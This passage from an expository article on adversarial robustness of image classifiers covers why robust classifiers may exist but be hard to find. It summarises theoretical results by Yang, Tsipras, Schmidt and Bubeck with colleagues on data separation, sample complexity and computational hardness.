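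Different photographs are nearly always at least 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, whether or not they show the same kind of object, because a difference of 55 steps in just one of their 3,072 colour values is enough. If all distinct images were that far apart, a robust function would exist for any labelling, even a random one. The argument therefore depends much more on the spacing of the images than on what the labels mean.

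The construction also requires knowing every possible image of each category. A learner has only the training images, and a new image of a cat may be closer in pixel values to a training image of a truck than to any training image of a cat. The measured gap doesn't prevent this, because it sets only a minimum distance to the truck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset don't imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution. But they also constructed networks that are accurate and robust on some of these datasets, as evidence that the class contains such networks.

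Their result counters one argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. Tsipras and colleagues devised a problem in which each input has one number that usually equals the label and many noisy numbers that are weakly related to the label. They proved that no classifier for this problem can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues reply that the problem's categories overlap, unlike those in the image datasets, and that the theorem applies only when an attacker can move each number by at least the distance between the two categories' means.

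Barati and colleagues reply that classifiers that are robust around each training point may not combine into one continuous function. But Yang and colleagues construct their scores from the distance to a set, which is continuous on the whole space, so the scores are continuous there too. A more serious objection is that a robust function may exist in the class but be too hard to find.

### Why a robust classifier may be hard to find

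In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn distinguish four possible reasons why known algorithms return vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

They cite the theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi about images from a generator in support of the first. They cite human vision against it, as Pal and colleagues later did. They suspect that a generator of realistic images would have to stretch distances so much that the theorem's guarantee becomes useless. They also note that a simple classifier that uses only the distance from the centre is robust on the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where trained networks fail.

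The main evidence for the second comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper proves that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model family. Its theorem concerns two Gaussian categories. In an illustrative case, each input has 3,072 numbers, and each number has a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 1 or −1 in one category and the opposite mean in the other. A linear classifier can be trained by reversing the signs of the examples labelled minus, then using the average of all the training examples as its weights.

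With a single training example, this classifier is right on nearly all new inputs, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels out in the score. But an attacker who can change each input number by 0.5 can choose the sign of each change to do the most harm. The noise then adds up, and the error rises to about 93%. With ten training examples, the weights are accurate enough that the classifier almost always withstands the same attack. In general, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow in proportion to √d.

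Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider this growth modest. They prove that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a learner can find one nearly as good with a number of examples proportional to log N, by choosing the candidate with the lowest error under attack on the training data. For example, if one of 2^3072 candidates is perfectly robust, then by their formula about 85,000 examples of each category are enough to get the error under attack below 10%. For continuous families, they replace N with the number of representative cases needed to approximate the whole family, which gives similar results for data from neural generators.

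The learner in this proof may have to check all 2^3072 candidates, which no computer could do. This computational limit is the third possible reason, and their main theorem proves that it can occur. In the tasks they constructed, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a classifier that resists large changes, but no efficient algorithm of a certain type can find one that resists even tiny changes. An efficient algorithm can still learn an accurate linear classifier for these tasks.

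Algorithms of this type query the average of some function of the input and label over the whole distribution, and receive an answer with a small error. They have no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description, because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples. In the hard tasks, the categories differ only in a few random directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They are well separated in these directions, but their means, variances and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. Unless a query is aligned with the hidden directions, its answer is almost the same for both categories. So the learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

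A task like this can still be easy to learn without robustness if, for example, each input includes an additional number that reveals the label through a tiny difference in its value. Any efficient learner would find that number, and any attacker could erase that difference. The number would be a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The data would also contain robust features, but the learner could not find them.

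The obstacle in this theorem lies in the task and the algorithm. A larger hypothesis class wouldn't help, since the class may already contain the robust classifier. Vardi and colleagues identified a different obstacle, in which gradient methods tend to find fragile networks even though robust ones exist. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn can't rule out that some other type of algorithm would solve their tasks, but they point out that the only known exceptions involve solving linear systems over finite fields.

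Nobody has proved that recognising photographs is hard in this way. In 2018, the best defence for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy below 50% under attack. The current leader reaches 73.71% and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, about 6,000 for every original training image. At least part of the weakness in 2018 therefore came from a shortage of data or the methods of the time, and nobody has proved how much of the remaining weakness is due to computational hardness.
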